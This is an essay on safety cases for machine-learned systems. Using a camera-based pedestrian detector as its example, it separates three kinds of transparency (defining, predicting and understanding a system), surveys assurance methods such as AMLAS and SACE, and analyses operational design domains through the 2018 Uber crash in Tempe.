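# Definability, Predictability and Understandability: Three Kinds of Transparency in Safety Cases for Learned Systems

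## What a safety case is, and why learned systems strain it

A safety case is an argument, laid out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. Standards and regulations call for one in fields such as nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*). Some developers now also write them for learned systems, which have at least one part whose behaviour came from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. It is hard to argue that such a part is safe, and people who worry about this tend to ask for "transparency". That word can mean definability (stating the system's limits and keeping it inside them), predictability (foreseeing what it will do) or understandability (grasping how it works). How much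 each helps a safety case depends on what the case needs and which of those needs training leaves unmet.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to assure safety by following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules gave developers little reason to work out whether the whole system was safe, and safety cases grew out of that criticism. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list what a safety case must contain: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which these hold. The objective is an outcome, such as a risk below some threshold, so following a standard or running the best available tests isn't enough. The system is assumed to be unsafe by default. Typically the developer writes the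 case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides.

Critics of the method say a safety case can create false confidence, because a good one is very hard to write and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

A hypothetical car uses a camera-based pedestrian detector to trigger emergency braking. A neural network takes frames from the camera and reports where any pedestrians are, and conventional software applies the brakes if one of them is on a collision course. In this example, the safety requirement is at most one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters. An encounter is one pedestrian in the car's path, regardless of how many frames the camera takes of that person, and a miss is an encounter in which the detector fails to report the pedestrian in time for braking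 to help.

Two notations are commonly used to lay out the argument. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York in the early 1990s, presents it as a diagram. The top box, a *goal*, states the overall claim, here that the detector meets the one-in-10,000 requirement. Smaller goals sit below it, for instance that the detector met the requirement in testing, that the test encounters resemble those on the road, and that the detector in the car behaves like the one on the test bench. A *strategy* explains how the smaller goals support the larger one. The branches end in *solutions*, which are references to evidence such as a test report. *Context*, *assumptions* and *justifications* are attached to the side. The context here is the declared domain, meaning the conditions under which the makers say the system may be used. An assumption applies to everything beneath it,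 so "the brakes respond within their rated time" needs to be written only once. No goal may support itself, even indirectly.

When an author draws three sub-goals under a goal, they assert that the three together are enough to establish it, and a reviewer can challenge that assertion. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) points out that the diagram does not make the assertion true.

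Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation from the firm Adelard, has fewer parts. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, an argument explains why the material below it supports it, and evidence sits at the bottom. CAE also comes with a restricted set of moves for getting from one level to the next, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists as five "blocks":

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, such as daytime and night-time encounters.
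- Concretion makes a vague claim precise: "rarely misses pedestrians" becomes "at most one in 10,000".
- Calculation derives a value, or proves it.
- Evidence incorporation attaches a result directly to the claim it supports.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object.

Each move may need a side-claim to justify it, and substitution needs the most scrutiny. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes substitution as converting "something measured" into "something useful". For the braking detector, this means converting a miss rate on recorded or simulated encounters into a miss rate on the road. If the recordings contain hardly any children, a reviewer has a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim or the step from evidence to claim.

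### What training removes

The ordinary software in the braking system shows what a conventional safety case relies on. Suppose the requirement is to brake when a collision is less than four seconds away. A programmer writes a line that compares the time to collision with four seconds. A reviewer can trace the requirement to that line and back. A tester who knows the program branches at four seconds will try 3.9 and 4.1 seconds.

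Nobody can write the corresponding lines for "this is a pedestrian". Instead, developers collect $n$ example images $x_i$, each with a label $y_i$ that marks the pedestrians in it, and assume that some unknown function $f$ relates the two:

$$T = \{(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)\}, \qquad y_i = f(x_i)$$

Training then searches for a function $h$ that approximates $f$. It adjusts the network's parameters, often many millions of them, to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how far the outputs of $h$ are from the labels. Developers hope that $h$ will also be right about images outside $T$.

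The first thing a learned system lacks is a complete specification. The training examples define the right answer only for the images in the set. A team that could write the full specification would have little need for training, but certification regimes expect one anyway. Rueß and Burton (2022), who also use emergency braking as their example in *Safe AI*, count correct and complete specification before operation among the assumptions of safety engineering that no longer hold.

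Learned systems also lose traceability. DO-178C, the aviation standard for software, requires links in both directions between requirements and code. In a trained network the code that runs is generic arithmetic, and the behaviour depends on the weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes an aviation report on neural networks that describes the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic". It also argues that trained systems break the assumption that identical inputs give identical outputs. That is a fair description of a chatbot that samples its words at random, but it is mostly wrong for a pedestrian detector with frozen weights, which will normally return the same answer for the same frame. The problem with the detector is that nobody can tell by reading the requirements or the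 weights what it will return for a new frame.

That leaves testing, which is also harder to direct. For aircraft and medical devices, tests must trace back to requirements, and *RBT4DNN* (2025) describes tools that take a formal specification, divide the inputs into classes that the system should treat alike, and generate tests to cover each class. Such a specification is hard to write for camera images. The network also has no visible branches for testers to target, so two frames that look identical to a tester may fall on different sides of an unknown boundary.

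It is sometimes possible to test every input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents a method that checks a network against its formal specification at every point of a discretised input space, which gives the coverage that DO-178C-style methods require and that no finite sample of tests can give. This works when the inputs are few and coarse, but a single high-definition frame holds over six million values, and at 256 levels each, the number of possible frames has about 15 million digits.

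General-purpose models strain the safety case further. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what such a model can do only after training it, and that a supplier may update the model inside a product after the product's owner has argued that the product is safe.

### AMLAS: an argument built around data

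The best-developed response for bounded components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which a York group first set out in Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues' *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). Each of its six stages ends with a GSN argument pattern, a diagram whose blanks the developers fill in with the documents and results from that stage. Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a stop-sign detector. The published system closest to the braking example is SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that runs only in a simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its complete AMLAS safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022).

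In Stage 1, scoping, the developers start from the hazards of the whole vehicle and work out what the component must achieve, whatever technology it uses. The SMIRK team found two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and braking for something that isn't a pedestrian ("ghost braking"). They judged a missed pedestrian the more severe but also the more controllable, because the driver can still brake. Rueß and Burton argue instead that emergency braking has to work faster than a human can react. Counting the driver as a backup would justify a looser limit on the detector. AMLAS does not resolve this disagreement. The argument at this stage includes the assumption that the hazard analysis was right, and the evidence for that belongs in the safety case for the whole car.

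**Stage 2, requirements.** The developers turn the safety requirement into a score the model must meet. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues start with a tolerable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. They account for how many signs a car passes and how many frames it captures of each, and arrive at a requirement of correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres. They then convert this, along with limits on false detections and position errors, into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure for object detectors that combines all three. The model must reach this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obscuration and damage to the sign. The developers use expert review or simulation as evidence that the new numbers preserve the intent of the original requirement.

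I think these conversions are where a case is easiest to get wrong, and the braking example shows why.

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of frames, and the software brakes if the detector finds one in any of four frames. If misses were independent, all four would fail with probability $0.05^4$, or about 0.06 in 10,000, well within the requirement. But misses are not independent, because the frames show the same person in the same coat against the same wall. If one pedestrian in 1,000 is someone the detector never finds, the miss rate is at least 10 in 10,000, however many frames the camera takes. The SMIRK requirements partly address this by requiring that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one frame.

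In stage 3, the developers write requirements for the data, and these serve much of the purpose of a specification. They cover relevance to the place of use, completeness across its conditions, balance between classes, and accuracy of the labels. The developers then produce evidence that the data meet these requirements. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so someone has to find and remove the irrelevant signs. Images of heavy rain are also scarce, so synthetic ones fill the gap.

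The developers also divide the data into a development set, an internal test set and a verification set that they hold back until the end. SMIRK's 4,928 simulated pedestrian scenarios use only eight human figures, and the team split the scenarios by figure. They trained the network on three adults, and the verification set included a child and a construction worker who were not in the training data. This is a harder and more informative test than new frames of the same three adults would have been, though eight figures still represent the public poorly.

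In **stage 4, learning**, the evidence is a log of design decisions and the reasons for them, along with the results on the internal test data. Training involves chance, so developers produce many candidate models, several of which may pass. Choosing between a model with fewer misses and one with fewer false alarms is a safety decision, even if it looks like routine model selection.

In stage 5, verification, a process independent of development runs the chosen model on the verification data, which should over-represent realistic hard cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Mathematical proof can sometimes supplement these tests. In the stop-sign example, a tool proves that fog below a certain level cannot change how the model classifies any image in the verification set. The proof covers only those images and that model of fog, and such proofs do not yet scale to the networks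 used in many industrial applications.

**Stage 6, deployment.** The model installed in the car may differ slightly from the one that passed verification. For example, a lightweight software library might store the weights at lower precision, so the developers rerun the verification on the real hardware. They also log the assumptions that the argument depends on and monitor whether these still hold in use. Problems found during deployment can send developers back to the first stage. When a hospital project applied AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, deployment exposed hazardous conditions that the design-stage analysis had not identified, and the team had to revisit that analysis.

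AMLAS lets a reviewer trace a hazard to a test result without relying on readable code, but how well this works remains uncertain. Paterson and colleagues list open questions about how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements, justify the four data properties on safety grounds, and keep the evidence valid throughout the system's life. The method also focuses on supervised learning and does not address large language models.

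Little of this evidence concerns the inside of the network. Borg and colleagues gave interpretability a medium priority, and SMIRK's models do not explain their outputs, yet the team considers its evidence sufficient. Anyone who thinks safety requires near-complete understanding would disagree. An assessor reading the braking detector's file would find a description of the operating environment, many test results, and almost nothing about why the network identifies one shape as a person and another as a lamp post. The assessor would therefore ask where the detector works, what it will do, and how it works.

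## Three separate goals: defining, predicting and understanding a system

The assessor's three questions about the braking detector are each about its relation to something else. Definability relates a system to a set of conditions, predictability to a forecaster, and understandability to a person. People who call a system "transparent" usually don't specify the conditions, forecaster or person, which makes it easy to offer evidence for one goal as if it supported another.

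### The definitions

A system is *definable* to the degree that people can state its scope and limits, check whether the present situation falls inside them, and keep the system from acting when it doesn't. The scope is the declared domain, $D$, which driving engineers call the operational design domain. For the braking detector it might be daylight, at most light rain, and a speed below 50 km/h. The makers choose $D$, and a light sensor, a rain sensor and the speedometer can enforce it. The limits are the edges of the competence region, $C$, which contains the conditions under which the detector in fact meets its safety requirement. Nobody chooses $C$. It comes out of training, and the makers can only estimate it. A safety case needs

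$$D \subseteq C$$

and a team can write down a perfectly clear $D$ in an afternoon without any grounds for believing this.

"Definability" is not a standard term in safety engineering. The closest terms are "scope of validity" and "specifiability". Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, define specifiability as the extent to which a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely. Specifiability is stricter than definability, because a system's scope can be defined as "daylight, light rain, below 50 km/h" without specifying which pixels show a pedestrian. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) calls a complete specification infeasible for all but the most trivial applications.

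A scope can still have the same problem as a specification if one of its conditions is a word rather than a measurement. Delseny and colleagues look up "pedestrian" in a dictionary and find that it means a person going on foot, which excludes wheelchair users. Writing "person" instead includes them, but the dictionary then leads to "human", and each replacement needs defining in turn. A car can use a sensor to check for rain, but no sensor can check that everyone nearby is the kind of person the makers had in mind.

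Mathematical logicians use "definability" differently, calling a set definable if some formula in a given formal language is true of exactly its members. So the even numbers are definable in arithmetic as every $x$ for which $x = y + y$ for some $y$. Logicians don't require a way to check membership, but a car's declared domain would be useless without one. For example, once logicians have numbered all computer programs, the set of programs that eventually halt is definable in arithmetic, although no procedure can decide for every program whether it belongs.

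A system is *predictable* to the degree that a given forecaster can foresee its states, outputs or failures. The claim "the detector is predictable" is too vague to check unless it specifies the forecaster, what is being forecast, the information available, the lead time and the accuracy. A checkable claim would be that the test team, knowing only the weather and the route, can forecast the detector's miss rate for next week to within a factor of two.

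Predictability also differs from reliability. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) notes that a failure can be predictable. A detector that misses every pedestrian in thick fog is useless there but entirely predictable, so its makers can remove thick fog from $D$. A forecaster's confidence is not enough to show that a system is predictable. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) studies how far users *feel* able to predict a system, which matters for design but is not evidence that they can.

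A system is *understandable* to the degree that a given person can grasp how and why it does what it does. In an example from *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), an object falls off a table in plain view, and how well an onlooker understands the fall depends on how much physics they know. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) includes the audience in its definition of an explanation, which is information that helps a representative of some target group understand something, in some context and for some goal.

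Writers mean different things by "how and why". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) separates mechanistic understanding (how does it work?) from functional understanding (what is it for?). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) defines understandability as letting a human understand how a model works without explaining its internal structure. By that standard, a good manual might make the braking detector understandable. Here, "understanding" means mechanistic understanding. Someone who understands the detector can say which internal steps led to an output and what the output would have been if one of those steps had gone differently.

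### Whether one goal guarantees another

Defining, predicting and understanding a system are separate goals, because meeting one does not guarantee meeting either of the others. Four cases are enough to provide counterexamples to all six possible guarantees.

The double pendulum, one rod swinging from the end of another, is a standard example of chaos. A physics student can derive its equations of motion from Newton's laws and explain any swing after the fact. Forecasting is much harder, because a small error $\delta_0$ in the measured starting angle grows roughly exponentially:

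$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0 e^{\lambda t}, \qquad T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the growth rate, $\Delta$ is the largest error the student can tolerate, and $T$ is the time until the error gets that large. Suppose errors grow tenfold every second, so that $\lambda$ is about 2.3. A student who measures the angle to 0.001 degrees and can tolerate an error of 10 degrees can forecast four seconds ahead. An instrument a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only three seconds. Studying the mechanism further would not extend it at all, because the student already understands the mechanism.

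Still, the tip of the lower rod can never be further from the pivot than the combined length of the rods, so anyone can predict where it is safe to stand. That may be the only prediction a safety case needs.

Aspirin is the reverse case, because people could predict its effect for some 70 years without understanding it. It went on sale in 1899, and doctors could soon predict that it would bring down a fever. Nobody knew how it did so until 1971, when the pharmacologist John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins. Decades of accurate predictions about ordinary fevers also didn't reveal the drug's limits. Around 1980, studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox.

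Aircraft makers already use parts that they can predict better than they understand. Delseny and colleagues describe how aviation authorities assess off-the-shelf processors so complex that aircraft makers have to treat them partly as black boxes. The authorities look at how long a processor has been in service, how widely customers use it, and whether new faults are being found less often. Delseny and colleagues doubt that this approach will work for learned components. A processor has a strictly specified instruction set and a vast record of use in ordinary devices, whereas a network trained for one task has a short record and meets more varied conditions.

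A system can have a clearly defined and enforced scope without being predictable or understandable. Suppose a supplier sells the pedestrian detector as a sealed unit, without releasing its weights or any test results. The label reads "daylight, light rain, below 50 km/h", and sensors switch the unit off in any other conditions. The buyer knows the conditions in which the unit will operate, but can't predict what it will report or explain its reports.

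Finally, understanding a system does not guarantee knowing its limits. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes how the American company FICO trains its credit models with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through a fixed curve. FICO cites interpretability as a reason. Anyone who reads the weights can see that a lower debt ratio raises the score. But borrowers can lower the ratio by requesting a higher credit limit without spending more, which makes them no more likely to repay. If this became common enough, the score would be worthless. The point at which that would happen depends on the borrowers, so nobody can find it by studying the weights.

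Even the sign of a weight can depend on something outside the formula, such as the choice of inputs. In another of Lipton's examples, a linear model might associate flu vaccination with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

These cases show that one goal can be met without another, but not that the goals are unrelated. Definability is probably the least independent of the three. A buyer who established that $D \subseteq C$ for the sealed unit would know that it misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 inside $D$, which is a prediction of its miss rate, though not of its next output.

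Understanding a system can also reveal its limits. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) discusses an image classifier that reliably tells wolves from huskies in testing but may be relying on snow in the background. Anyone who learns this can guess that it will misclassify a husky in snow. Lipton similarly describes a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Only someone who understood the hospitals as well as the model could see that using it to decide who needs treatment would have removed the care that kept those patients alive.

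Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons law, makes the stronger claim that people who can't sufficiently understand an autonomous weapon can't sufficiently predict what it will do, and so can't make sound legal judgements about it. Aspirin is a counterexample to this as a general rule, because doctors could predict its effects before they knew how it worked. The claim is more plausible for weapons, because an army may use one in a place and against an opponent for which nobody has a comparable record. Forecasters would then have to rely mainly on their understanding of how the weapon works.

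### Predicting a network by running a copy

Since the braking detector's weights are frozen, an engineer with a copy of the network can feed it any frame and learn what the detector in the car would report. The engineer therefore seems able to predict the detector perfectly without using statistics or understanding the weights.

But the copy needs the frame, which does not exist until a pedestrian is in front of the car. By then the original has the frame too, and the copy finishes no sooner. An engineer who wants to know on Monday what the detector will do on Friday can run the copy on last week's recordings, but has to assume that Friday's frames will resemble them, which is the usual problem with testing. The copy also repeats the original's mistakes. If the detector reports an empty road when a child is crossing, so does the copy, and its output does not show that this is a failure.

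Running a copy of a system can predict its outputs when the inputs exist in advance. A hospital that plans to run a frozen classifier over an archive of 10,000 X-rays can run a copy the night before and know every output. The same network may be quite unpredictable to someone who has neither the inputs nor the time to run the copy. The definition of predictability therefore has to include the forecaster's information and lead time. Without them, every deterministic program would count as predictable, even one that often surprised its makers.

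Some of the confusion comes from older vocabulary. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster called a machine "trivial" if its output depends only on its current input, and "non-trivial" if its inputs also change an internal state that affects later outputs. *Mind and Machine* explains "trivial" as "predictable". By von Foerster's definition, a frozen detector that treats each frame separately is trivial, but one that tracks people from frame to frame is non-trivial, and a copy of it would need the whole history of frames to reproduce its outputs.

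"Repeatability" is a better name for what the copy demonstrates. The DEEL group counts it as a separate property (Pagetti, 2022, *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*). It is useful because investigators can replay the frames from a crash and see exactly what the network did. A real double pendulum lacks it, because nobody can release one twice from precisely the same angle.

### How other writers divide transparency

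No standard source sets out definability, predictability and understandability together. Several schemes partly cover this three-way distinction, and some merge goals that the cases above show to be separate.

Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, summarises what he calls a common view that testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, while a system that people can inspect allows further methods of checking. He describes a spectrum from black box to transparent, with neural networks and evolved programs near one end and logic-based systems near the other. But the order of the pendulum and the aspirin of 1950 on such a spectrum depends on whether it measures understanding or prediction, because people understood the pendulum better but could predict the effects of aspirin better.

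Two of the writers Muehlhauser quotes point to the separate goals. Blay Whitby wrote in 1996 that people can know that a neural network works, and test it on a number of cases, but will not typically know exactly how it works. John Fox warned in 1993 that formal methods, which prove that a system meets its specification, are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use. Fox's warning concerns definability, and it applies to the systems that Muehlhauser ranks as most transparent.

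Muehlhauser also doubts the ranking itself. A logic-based system with 200 rules may be clearer than a 200-node Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependencies), but he asks whether it would still be clearer with 100,000 rules against 100,000 nodes. He also asks how much of any system's transparency comes from the interface people use to inspect it.

Lipton's taxonomy is more finely divided. He separates post-hoc explanations from transparency, by which he means a grasp of how the model works, and distinguishes three levels of transparency:

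- *Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, such as a branch of a decision tree for patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- *Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution. In 2016 Lipton saw no such guarantee for deep learning.

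Researchers still sort models by simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses all three levels and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. Decomposability fits well under understandability. Algorithmic transparency is closer to predictability because it lets people predict how training will turn out.

Simulatability mixes the two goals. Someone who steps through a model's calculations by hand can produce its output without knowing why the weights have the values they do. Lipton notes a related problem with decision trees, whose size can grow much faster than the path to any one answer. A balanced tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep has about a million end points, so a person can easily follow one path to the right output but can't consider the whole tree at once. Lipton adds that a linear model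 with enough inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network. None of his three levels concerns where a model stops working, which he discusses separately under "transferability".

*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2019) merges the three goals most plainly. Its heading "goal and behaviour scrutability and interpretability" covers whether a system's goals are explainable, whether its behaviour is predictable and whether its internal states are interpretable. The braking detector could get a different answer to each question. The survey suggests restricting a system's range of behaviour, which makes the system easier to predict and keep within limits but does not explain it. It also suggests explainability tools, which may help explain a system without making it easier to predict or limit. The survey separately covers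 "task precision", which is whether a formal metric determines success. This concerns what counts as working, not where the system works.

The DEEL group asked what properties a learned system should have for a certification authority to approve it. Pagetti lists eleven: explainability (or interpretability), data quality, robustness, repeatability, maintainability, auditability, specifiability, verifiability, provability, resilience and monitorability. Specifiability and monitorability belong roughly with definability, and explainability with understandability. Predictability is not on the list, though several of the properties support it. For instance, a locally robust system responds equivalently to similar inputs, so a forecaster can extend a result from one frame to similar ones. Auditability and maintainability fit none of the three goals, so a certifier would still need more from a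 system that met all three.

Two other schemes come close. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) lists model transparency, formal specification, and formal verification and testing as requirements for safe algorithms. The first two resemble understandability and definability, but the third is a way of getting evidence about a system, not a property of it. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study of military AI for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats predictability and understandability as two characteristics, meaning that the system should do what people expect and do it for reasons they can understand.

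However, many writers define understanding in terms of prediction. In *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Mittelstadt gives two accounts of interpretability. In the first, a human can understand the full set of causes of an output. In the second, which he takes from Kim and colleagues, a well-informed person can consistently predict the outputs. By the second account, doctors in 1950 could interpret aspirin because they could predict its effects. Delseny and colleagues do better by defining understanding as the ability to draw inferences about a system's behaviour *without relying on experiments*. Their definition excludes the doctors, whose predictions came from watching patients, but it still defines understanding by the inferences it allows.

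Prediction is an attractive test of understanding because researchers can score it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) measured simulatability as the share of multiple-choice questions about a formula's output that people answered correctly. Prediction also fits the ordinary use of the word "understanding". *Perceived System Predictability* asked 20 crowdworkers what "understanding an AI system" meant to them, and most mentioned predictability unprompted.

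Weller's list of eight kinds of transparency separates the goals further, with different entries for a developer who wants to understand how the system works, a user who wants to predict what it will do in unforeseen circumstances, and a society that wants to know its strengths and limitations. Weller mentions guessing a system's outputs as one test of understanding, and adds a second test of whether the person could recreate the system, given expert help and some tolerance for error. The second test is based on a remark attributed to the physicist Richard Feynman.

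The choice of test matters when its result is used in a safety case. Suppose an assessor correctly guesses the braking detector's output on 95 of 100 frames. This is evidence that the assessor can predict outputs on similar frames, but a reviewer has good reason to doubt that it shows the assessor understands the detector. Someone with a good memory for similar frames could pass the same test knowing nothing about the network, and the physics student, who does understand the pendulum, would fail an equivalent test on it after a few seconds of motion.

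## Definability: stating where a system works and where it stops

Answering the assessor's question about where the braking detector works involves three tasks. First, the makers have to state the declared domain, $D$, which they can do at a desk. Second, they have to show that $D$ lies inside the competence region, $C$, which takes evidence about the trained network. Third, the car has to detect during use when it has left $D$, which takes sensors that still work in the conditions the makers excluded.

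### Writing down the declared domain

The term "operational design domain" comes from SAE J3016, a standard that defines terms for driving automation. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, by Ryan and McDermid, quotes the definition in full. The definition covers the conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. It describes what the designers intended, so an operational design domain is $D$ and not evidence about $C$.

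The York group behind AMLAS gives the most detailed instructions for stating the domain in which a system is declared to work. AMLAS covers the trained component, and *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole vehicle or robot around it. The group calls the declared domain an "operational domain model". According to *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), it chose this name because the method isn't restricted to road vehicles.

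SACE begins with what the system does on its own and what it leaves to people. The braking system detects pedestrians and applies the brakes, and the driver does everything else. The developers then list the conditions of use. For the detector, the list might look like this:

| Condition | Declared limit | How the car could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Below 50 km/h | Speedometer |
| Light | Daylight | Light sensor, though it may not register glare from a low sun |
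| Weather | At most light rain, no fog or snow | Rain sensor, which does not measure fog |
| Road type | Urban streets, no motorways | Map and satellite positioning, which may miss a temporary diversion |
| Kinds of pedestrian | Adults and children, on foot, in wheelchairs or pushing bicycles | Only the camera and the detector itself |

Developers can use the kinds of pedestrian listed in the last row to decide what to collect and test, but the list doesn't restrict which pedestrians the detector will encounter, because no separate sensor can enforce it.

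How finely to divide each condition is a matter of judgement. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area, where a domain that mentions only "people" would miss differences between children and adults that affect safety. Similarly, a domain for an office robot that mentions only "doors" would miss translucent ones, which some sensors can't detect. But finer divisions quickly increase the number of combinations. Five conditions with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, and ten give more than a million.

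The developers next describe scenarios, which are sequences of events inside the domain, such as a car and a pedestrian both approaching a crossing without signals. Nobody can list every scenario on an urban street. Hawkins and colleagues recommend review by people with varied experience, simulation so that the reviewers picture the same events, and comparison with data from systems already in operation. If the developers overlook a scenario, they don't analyze its hazards, even though the declared domain includes it.

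Finally, the developers argue that the system can do its job safely throughout the declared domain. In the SACE argument pattern, they support this claim by arguing that the domain model includes every element that could affect safety, in enough detail. Reviewers can judge that reasonably well for a mechanical part, but for a trained network, the elements that affect safety depend on what the network responds to, which the reviewers don't know.

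### Why nobody can show that the list is complete

If a conventional program never reads the colour of a pedestrian's coat, the colour can't change its output. A neural network reads every pixel, so anything that changes the pixels could affect the output, including the coat, the wall behind it, dirt on the lens and an advertisement across the street. The developers list the conditions they think of, and the training data stand in for the rest of the specification.

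Training data may not match even the conditions that the developers wrote down. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, studied a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Part of its declared domain was a "landing cone", defined by ranges for six numbers: the aircraft's distance from the runway, two angles of approach, and its roll, pitch and yaw. The training set contained 12,212 synthetic images with all six values recorded, so it was easy to check them against the cone, which would not be possible for conditions such as "ordinary clothing" or "typical streets". Only 64% of the images were inside the cone.

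In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use a detector of European traffic signs to distinguish three sources of error. A Chinese sign is outside the declared domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but may appear in too few training images for the network to learn. The network may also fail to learn another European sign because of how the developers configured the training. For the pedestrian detector, the equivalents might be a person in a blizzard, a person on crutches when the training data contains few such people, and a person in a wheelchair whom the network misses despite many training examples.

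A weather sensor can help with the blizzard. The people on crutches and in the wheelchair are inside $D$ but outside $C$, so the car has no declared limit to enforce. More data might help with the person on crutches, and a change to the training might help with the person in the wheelchair, but somebody has to discover each gap first. Tests can bound the average miss rate over the encounters they sample, but the developers choose those encounters using the same list of conditions that may be incomplete.

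### The domain the network has learned

In 2024 Ryan and McDermid argued that this problem is worse than a few missing entries. Engineers design a physical component to work within a certain temperature range, for example, and a thermometer shows when the temperature leaves that range. A human operator understands the setting much as the designers do, and can act when something is wrong. A neural network has neither safeguard. It works on arrays of numbers, and the boundaries it has learned need not match any distinction that people would draw. Fog and rain are hard for people to see through, but they may not be the conditions in which the network performs worst.

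Ryan and McDermid give the example of a photograph in which the object detector YOLOv5 labels street art on a building as a bus. A team could define the system's domain as city streets in daylight and dry weather without thinking of murals. Once somebody finds the error, the team can add murals to the tests, but Ryan and McDermid think that tightening the domain, testing more unusual cases and adding data will at best prevent a few more errors. These measures may also give the team false confidence.

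They propose to work from the model instead. Developers would still use a human-written domain to design and train the network, but would then "interrogate" the trained network to find where it actually works and describe the gaps in terms a safety analyst can use. For each gap, the analyst would look for a remedy elsewhere in the system. For instance, if a camera system mistakes a flat wall for a bus, radar distance measurements might override it. The team would retrain the network only if a gap posed a severe risk and nothing else could address it more effectively, because retraining can move the boundaries and make the earlier analysis out of date.

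Ryan and McDermid do not provide a method of interrogation. They say they are unsure how feasible the approach is, and that translating the network's internal model into real-world terms is a substantial challenge. It is also unclear how a car should respond when the network leaves its learned domain for a single frame and then returns.

Their other example is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber had restricted testing in the area to mapped routes, speeds up to 45 mph, roads other than highways, and weather without heavy rain or snow. It allowed testing in any light. All the declared conditions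 held that night. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car was on its mapped route and within Uber's speed limit.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next three seconds the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". It became "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, "other" at 1.5 and "bicycle" again at 1.2. The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it repeatedly treated a person walking across the road as a stationary object or as traffic in the next lane. When it finally predicted a collision, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms.

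The car could have stopped in time. It was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and braking within the system's own limits would have taken a little over 40 metres.

The unstable labels fit Ryan and McDermid's argument, since no one could have predicted them from a list of roads, speeds and weather. But engineers could have found two other weaknesses by reading the design. The software dropped an object's history whenever its label changed, and it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. A team could also have put two ordinary descriptions, "a person crossing away from a crosswalk" and "a person pushing a bicycle", in the declared domain and tested them. The crash is therefore better evidence that Uber's domain was too coarse than that no human-written domain could have been good enough.

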